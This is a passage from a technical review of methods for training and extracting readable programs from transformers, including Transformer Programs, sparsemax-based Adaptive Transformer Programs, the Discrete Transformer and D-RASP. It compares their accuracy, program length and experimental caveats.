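To fix the histogram errors, Lee and colleagues changed the training data so that 45% of examples had high counts. In 60% of these, all tokens were identical, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the string. They then retrained the whole model with five seeds, and all five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

The new data added the label seven and also provided more training examples with counts of six, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Lee and colleagues also give an exhaustive failure count for only one seed without the new data, so the improvement across seeds is hard to measure. Still, all five models trained with the new recipe were faultless, which is strong evidence that it works for this task.

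A similar treatment of sorting mostly made things worse. Lee and colleagues tried six recipes. Three added strings with high counts. One targeted the remaining failures, which were strings of five or six tokens with one value three or four times and every other value once. The last two recipes, called coverage here, kept a base of distinct ordinary examples and added both kinds of difficult string. The table shows how many of the 19,530 inputs each model got wrong:

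| Training data | Share added | Failures for the five seeds | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 | 9 |
| High counts | 15% | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 | 67 |
| High counts | 30% | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 | 128 |
| High counts | 45% | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 | 47 |
| Targeted failures | 30% | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 | 22 |
| Coverage | 30% | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 | 2 |
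| Coverage | 50% | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 | 14 |

With 45% high-count examples, the models from every seed learned to sort six identical tokens, but each model failed on more inputs overall. The number of failures doesn't rise or fall steadily with the share of added examples, which suggests chance plays a large part.

One model out of 30 made no errors. Lee and colleagues note that this isn't a reliable fix, since they found it by trying many recipes, and the same seed had 14 failures when they raised the share to 50%. The 30% coverage recipe may be better than its mean suggests, because four of its five models had at most four failures and the fifth accounts for nearly all of the total. With only five seeds, one bad run can change which recipe looks better.

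The sizes of the two input spaces probably explain part of the contrast. Sorting has so few possible inputs that a training set of 16,000 distinct examples would include most of them. A model can then do well by learning many special cases, and repeated high-count strings replace inputs it would otherwise have seen. Lee and colleagues also suspected that repeated examples were displacing distinct ones, and designed the coverage recipes in response. For histogram, 16,000 examples cover less than 5% of the input space, so the model has to rely on a general rule. A single numerical head already supplies that rule, and the new examples mainly had to correct how the classifier used the head's counts.

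More data of the ordinary kind doesn't necessarily help either. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues increased the training set from 16,200 to 40,500 examples. Mean token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 69.16%, and all five new models scored below all five old ones. They kept the number of epochs at 250, so the number of training steps also rose, from about 8,000 to 20,000. The result doesn't show that the additional examples themselves caused the drop.

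### Larger gains with more changes

On other tasks, the share of complete answers that were right rose much more after Lee and colleagues changed the data. They warn that they changed several things together:

| Task | New emphasis in the data | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Balance of one-digit and two-digit numbers | 2.73% | 58.48% | More examples, wider variables, no separation of training and test problems |
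| Addition with hints | The same | 39.66% | 65.20% | More examples, no separation of training and test problems |
| Frequency ranking | Ties between the most frequent values | 16.45% | 57.60% | More examples, wider variables, no strings shorter than three, more ties in the test |
| Double histogram | A wider spread of highest counts | 97.45% | 100.00% | More examples, wider variables, longer training, longer strings |

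The ranking scores come from different test distributions, and the later one is for the soft model. The double histogram score is the best of the five runs described earlier, whose final programs scored between 32.01% and 100%. So changing the data improved the best program, but training still did not reliably produce good ones.

The lack of separation between training and test problems affects what the addition score measures. There are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. The new recipe requested 50,000 examples and allowed repeats, so if most of them went into training, the training data would have included more than 90% of all possible problems. In that case, the score of 58.48% mainly measures how well the program fits problems used in training, and it often gets even those wrong.

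Lee and colleagues raised the best addition score to 76.30% with more heads and a different training length. That program still gives 31 for 19 + 22, because it drops the carry from the units. With hints, the best score was 84.22%, but that program gives 107 for 9 + 99.

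## Changes to the training method and what they achieved

Besides changing the training data, researchers have replaced the relaxation, the temperature schedule or the components. One group trains an ordinary transformer and then extracts a program from it.

### From softmax to sparsemax

A softmax gives every option a positive weight, so during training a component always receives traces of variables that the final program won't read. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, can give an option a weight of exactly zero. It returns the set of nonnegative weights summing to 1 that is closest to its inputs. It subtracts the same threshold from every input and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to 1.

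In the three-option draw used earlier, the sums of score and noise were 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3. At τ = 1, the threshold is 0.9, so the weights are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Softmax gives 0.37, 0.55 and 0.08.

Lai-Dang and colleagues start with the Gumbel-softmax and gradually replace it with a sparsemax of the same noisy scores. They call the resulting models Adaptive Transformer Programs. For scores *a* and noise *g*, the weights are

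```
z = (a + g) / τ
y = (1 − α) · softmax(z) + α · sparsemax(z)
α = (τ₁ − τ) / (τ₁ − τ₂)
```

As the temperature falls from τ₁ to τ₂, α rises from 0 to 1. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't give the two temperatures. Zhang and colleagues, who reuse the blend, set them to the start and end of their own schedule. Doing the same with the standard schedule, from 3.0 to 0.01, gives these weights for the draw above:

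| τ | α | Softmax | Sparsemax | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.22 | 0.43, 0.57, 0 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.37, 0.55, 0.08 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 | 0.32, 0.65, 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.03, 0.96, 0.00 |

With these settings, sparsemax takes over early. α passes one half at a temperature of about 1.5, around epoch 30 of 250.

Sparsemax returns a one-hot vector when the largest sum exceeds the second largest by at least τ. In this draw the difference is 0.4, so sparsemax's output is one-hot at τ = 0.4, while softmax gives the largest sum a weight of only 0.73. But sparsemax's derivative is then exactly zero, so any gradient has to come from the shrinking softmax part.

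A new draw of noise can bring the options close enough together for sparsemax to have a nonzero gradient again. For two options with equal scores at τ = 0.1, the sparsemax gradient is zero in 95% of draws and 5 in the other 5%. The average is almost exactly the true value of 0.25, but the standard deviation is 1.09, compared with 0.59 for softmax. Sparsemax gives later components cleaner inputs than softmax does, but its gradients are noisier.

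An appendix to the paper sets α to 1 above τ₁ and to 0 below τ₂, the reverse of what the formula gives. An implementation that followed the appendix would end training with softmax.

### Attention that also uses a score

Lai-Dang and colleagues also changed the categorical heads. Each head computes the usual categorical attention, which looks for a matching value, and a score-based attention, which ranks all keys by a learned real-valued function. A gate *g* between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

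```
A = g · A_categorical + (1 − g) · A_score
g = MLP( JSD(A_categorical, A_reference) )
```

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. The reference distribution starts uniform over positions. As the temperature falls, it moves towards a one-hot version of the head's own categorical attention, with a weight of τ/3 left on the uniform part. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a high divergence as a sign that the categorical attention is uncertain, so the gate should favour the score.

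The formulas fit this description poorly. At the start of training, a head that has firmly picked one of eight positions has a divergence of 0.50 from the uniform reference, while a head with no preference has a divergence of 0. At τ = 0.01, the reference almost equals the head's own choice, so a decided head's divergence is about 0.001 for every input. The gate then receives nearly the same value each time and can't respond to uncertainty in a particular case. The score may still help earlier in training by giving gradients a path that doesn't depend on an exact match.

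Mixed attention is also harder to turn into code. If *g* ends up between 0 and 1 and the two kinds of attention pick different positions, the head copies a blend of two values instead of one named value. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction procedure as essentially unchanged, and the code they print contains predicates and `select_closest` calls but no score function or gate. If the score still affects the trained model, this code can't match it exactly.

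### Counts that depend on position

Lai-Dang and colleagues also add positional encodings, some learned and some built from sine waves, to the numbers that a numerical head sums, so that a match can count for more at one position than at another.

This can help with frequency ranking, where ties go to the value that appears first. Suppose a match at position *j* adds 1 + 1/2^*j*. In the string 0, 1, 1, 0, the value 0 occurs at positions 1 and 4 and gets 2.5625, while the value 1 occurs at positions 2 and 3 and gets 2.375. The extra amounts for each value always sum to less than 1, so they never outweigh a difference in counts. When two values have equal counts, the one that appears first gets the higher total, so the totals alone are enough to rank the values.

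An MLP's lookup table becomes much larger if every position adds a different amount. The total over eight positions then depends on which of them match, not just how many, so it has up to 2⁸ = 256 values instead of nine. A table with two such inputs needs up to 65,536 entries instead of 81, or about 4.3 billion instead of 289 for sixteen positions. Listing every case therefore remains possible for short inputs in the first layer, but heads in later layers add up these totals and produce many more values.

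The classifier can use non-integer values without a lookup table. An MLP that reads them could run as a small network inside the Python code, but that part of the program would not be readable. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't explain how they convert these values.

The running counts that Menon and Beloglazov added to the input also carry information about order and remain integers, but they don't always help. They produced the large gain on double histogram described earlier with 16 token values, but with eight token values and the same maximum length, they lowered accuracy from 64.48% to 55.56%. Menon and Beloglazov describe their scores as whole-sequence accuracy, but their baseline of 72.95% on frequency ranking looks more like token accuracy. The model Lee and colleagues selected from 240 got only 16.45% of complete answers right.

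### Shorter programs, but not clearly better ones

Lai-Dang and colleagues tested all eight combinations of their three changes on frequency ranking:

| New relaxation | Score-gated attention | Position-aware counts | Accuracy | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 76.44% | 1,334 |
| Yes | – | – | 73.61% | 920 |
| – | Yes | – | 77.34% | 896 |
| – | – | Yes | 76.26% | 1,028 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 78.25% | 850 |
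| Yes | – | Yes | 75.01% | 939 |
| – | Yes | Yes | 78.62% | 938 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.80% | 894 |

The full method is 4.4 points more accurate than the baseline, and its program is a third shorter. Changing only the relaxation also makes the program much shorter, but lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. Across the four pairs of models in the table that differ only in the relaxation, the new one changes accuracy by −2.8, +0.9, −1.3 and +2.2 points, an average of about −0.25. The same comparison gives average gains of 3.4 points for score-gated attention and 1.3 points for position-aware counts.

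Each result is a single figure with no range across seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise. The baseline is also low, since Oosterlaar and colleagues reached 82.39% with the original method, which is higher than the result for the full adaptive method.

A "line" in this table is an active rule. Lai-Dang and colleagues count each branch and return statement in a predicate, each call that selects or aggregates, and the operations that compute the output scores. Any one of the three changes removes at least 300 lines from the baseline, and adding the others removes few or no more. The baseline might be an unusually long program, since it has 1,334 lines and the other seven have between 850 and 1,028.

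The code gets shorter when more query values share a branch. Sparsemax can't shorten it by making the matching rules sparser, because extraction leaves exactly one key value per row under either relaxation. For instance, the double histogram predicate shown earlier has seven branches, and its counterpart from the adaptive method has four. The counterpart matches positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7, which makes no more sense than the original rule.

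The programs for the language tasks also got shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The program for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. The program for judging whether film reviews are positive shrank from 3,972 lines to 773, and its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.9%. The program for finding names shrank much less, from 991 lines to 916, and its F1 score fell from 75.8 to 75.1.

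In a separate comparison, the column for score-gated attention repeats the results of the full method. The gain on double histogram, where the baseline is in dispute, therefore includes the other two changes, even though it appears to come from score-gated attention alone.

The most promising result was on reversing strings of up to 16 tokens with 16 token values. The full method reached 59.35%, while the unmodified method reached about 42% in the runs by Sochirca and colleagues. Sorting at the same size did not improve: the full method reached 87.6% and the unmodified method 88.09%.

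### Tests of other training recipes

Lee and colleagues implemented the adaptive method themselves and tested it on frequency ranking, along with a cyclic temperature schedule and the larger dataset described earlier. On addition, they tested position coupling, which gives digits with the same place value the same position number, and entropy regularization, which adds a term to the loss based on how spread out the probabilities of the options are. These are token accuracies for five seeds per recipe:

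| Task | Recipe | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency ranking | Comparator | 80.90% | 82.40% | 81.78% |
| Frequency ranking | Adaptive method | 60.13% | 68.91% | 64.98% |
| Frequency ranking | Cyclic temperature | 47.63% | 59.33% | 55.38% |
| Frequency ranking | More data | 68.01% | 70.11% | 69.16% |
| Addition | Comparator | 89.48% | 94.22% | 91.61% |
| Addition | Position coupling | 89.46% | 91.75% | 90.87% |
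| Addition | Entropy term, longer training | 90.34% | 96.98% | 93.03% |

On frequency ranking, every run with a changed training recipe did worse than every run with the original recipe. If a change made no difference, all five of its runs would score below all five original runs only once in 252 cases, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the difference.

The result of 64.98% shows that the published gain is fragile, but not which part of the method failed. In their version of the adaptive method, Lee and colleagues also changed the categorical and numerical embeddings. They used models with four layers of 16 heads, while Lai-Dang and colleagues searched among models with two or three layers and at most eight heads. Anyone reimplementing the method also has to choose the two transition temperatures. The size of the original task is unclear too, because the main text of the paper gives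 a maximum length of 8 for frequency ranking and an appendix gives 16.

The cyclic schedule started at a temperature of 2 instead of 3 and raised it again during training, for three cycles in all. Lee and colleagues didn't separate the schedule's effect from that of differences in the data. The schedule could still plausibly do harm, because each restart blends variables that the components had begun to read separately. If the three cycles were equally long and each lowered the temperature to 0.01, the last would have only about 47 epochs above τ = 0.1, compared with 149 in the standard schedule.

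Only the entropy recipe had a higher mean than its comparator, by 1.4 points. It did better with three seeds and worse with two, including the comparator's best seed. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The recipe also trained for 500 epochs instead of 250 and was set to use more data, so the entropy term may have contributed nothing.

### Numbers instead of categories

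Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer instead stores each variable as a single real number, so its components don't need to list all possible inputs. Training uses the softmax-sparsemax blend to choose variables and positions, while the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1.

An attention head uses a learned encoding to turn its query and key numbers into vectors, takes their dot product, and adds a learned score for the distance between the two positions. These scores have no upper limit, unlike those in a Transformer Program, so the noise does not necessarily make the head attend to the wrong position at low temperatures.

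All other computation happens in the final linear layer and in small MLPs, which usually read two numbers and return one. After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head fits a simple description, such as "copy from one position back" or "copy the largest of the last few values". For each MLP, they use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduces its outputs.

One task asks for the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two heads in the trained model copy the previous bit. With their contributions to the answer added together, the extracted code is

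```
product = 3.57 · (previous − 0.41) · (current − 0.41) − 0.61
output  = −0.56 · product + 0.17 · current + 0.17 · previous
```

| Current bit | Previous bit | Product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

The formula multiplies out to very nearly current + previous − 2 × current × previous, which is exactly the parity. The simplified formula is easier to read than a list of table entries, but it is fitted to the network's outputs and may not match them exactly.

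The extracted programs scored 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, scored 1.00 on 21. The Discrete Transformer's programs fell short on binary addition (0.99), balanced parentheses (0.98), division by 3 (0.67) and a simulation of motion in a magnetic field (0.02). The Discrete Transformer also produced programs with small errors for five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle.

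The tasks suit the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out rules that their symbolic regression couldn't express, such as testing for palindromes. For running totals and similar tasks, the model also receives its earlier answers, so it only has to add the next input to the last total. The program extracted for a running total fetches the next input from exactly nine positions back, which is correct only for sequences of ten inputs, the length used in training.

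Training was also much longer, at about 98,000 steps (50 epochs over a million examples with a batch size of 512), compared with fewer than 8,000 for Transformer Programs.

### Function first, structure later

Zhang and colleagues tracked two quantities on five tasks to see when the model becomes discrete: the share of read choices whose top option is already the final one, and the loss of the hard model minus the loss of the soft model. The soft model's loss fell first, and the gap between the two losses closed slightly later, as the read choices settled. This delay was clearest on two physics simulations.

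In the addition run by Lee and colleagues, the soft model was also good before the program was, but it got worse as the temperature fell. In the Discrete Transformer's tasks, the structure settled without the soft model getting worse. Sparsemax might be one reason, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model without it for comparison. The short programs, the long training and the unbounded attention scores could each also explain the difference.

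Zhang and colleagues tested the speed of annealing on one of the physics tasks, using a model much larger than necessary. Extending the schedule from 25 to 50 epochs reduced the training loss from 0.0037 to 0.0000024, and 100 epochs reduced it further to 0.0000004. A longer schedule also means more training steps, so slower annealing may not explain all of the improvement. They suggest that slower annealing gives training more time to determine which of the redundant components performs the computation.

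Redundant components also lengthen the program. A penalty on the size of the final layer's weights shortened three programs from 78 lines to 22, 85 to 42, and 96 to 34, while the errors stayed small. Unlike a sharper relaxation, this penalty directly reduces the number of variables that contribute to the answer.

Taking options away can steer training to a different program. The model normally finds the larger of two inputs by arithmetic in an MLP. Without MLPs, it learned a head that copies the larger value instead. In a simulated spring, each answer normally follows from the two before it:

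```
y_t = y_(t−1) − y_(t−2) + x_t
```

When Zhang and colleagues hid those two answers, the model found an equivalent rule:

```
y_t = −y_(t−3) + x_t + x_(t−1)
```

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second. In both cases gradient descent could find the alternative program, but didn't while the usual one was available.

Training with this method can still miss programs that the model could express. A model with two layers, each with two heads and two MLPs, failed to learn the parity of the last three bits when each MLP could read only two numbers. Its typical error was 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a constant guess. A solution existed, because an MLP in the first layer could compute the parity of two bits and one in the second could combine the result with the third bit. When Zhang and colleagues let each MLP read three numbers, so that one step was enough, the error fell to 0.000003.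 As in the reversal experiments, training found the single step but missed a composition of two steps that each work on their own.

### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues translate transformers trained in the usual way into D-RASP, their dialect of RASP. The method needs no separate blocks in the residual stream. At the first layer, the stream is the sum of a token part, E*t*, and a position part, P*p*, where *t* and *p* are one-hot vectors and E and P are the embedding matrices. A head with query matrix Q and key matrix K compares position *i* with position *j* by a product that splits into four terms:

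```
(E t_i + P p_i)ᵀ QᵀK (E t_j + P p_j)
    = t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK E) t_j      token with token
    + t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK P) p_j      token with position
    + p_iᵀ (PᵀQᵀK E) t_j      position with token
    + p_iᵀ (PᵀQᵀK P) p_j      position with position
```

These are the same four comparisons as in a Transformer Program with soft read gates. But here each comparison has its own matrix, whose rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so a reader can inspect each matrix separately.

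Later layers multiply the number of terms. To prune them, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each part, or at first to a group of parts. They penalize both the number of parts kept and any departure from the original model's predictions. They also replace layer normalization, which rescales the stream, with a linear operation. Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query".

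Gradient descent still selects the parts of the program through the trainable gates, but it does so after the original model has been trained. By then, the useful components have stopped changing and the model's predictions provide a fixed target.

Huang and colleagues extracted a program that finds the most frequent character by averaging the one-hot tokens over the whole string and outputting the one with the largest share. For "abbc" the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the answer is "b". Their sorting program repeatedly writes the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote, so 10, 15, 4, 9 becomes 4, 9, 10, 15. A categorical head in a Transformer Program can't rank keys this way.

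The extraction works mainly for models that have learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Model works on longer inputs | Tasks | Extraction succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
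| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Extraction counts as successful if the program has at least 90% agreement with the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens. Some failures come from the extraction method rather than the model. For nested brackets, extraction worked at maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, where replacing the layer normalization changed the model's behaviour.

When Huang and colleagues required a program to match its model only at the training lengths, they could extract programs from some of the models that fail on longer inputs, but not from others. So a transformer can perform well over a limited range of lengths without containing a short program that this method can find.

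These results show that a readable program can be obtained without discrete training when a task has a short program and an ordinary transformer learns the task. They don't yet show that this approach would solve the tasks on which Transformer Programs fail, because the tasks take a different form. Huang and colleagues' models write their answers one token at a time and can attend to what they have already written. To reverse a string without repeated tokens, such a model only has to find its last output token in the input and copy the token before it. It doesn't have to calculate the length of the string, which is the first step in the program that Friedman and colleagues' models failed to learn.

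Discrete training still has an advantage when a model has learned a poor solution. Lee and colleagues could trace individual wrong answers through the code of a Transformer Program. But a D-RASP program may agree with its model on only 90% of inputs, and a model without a short program has no code in which to trace the error.
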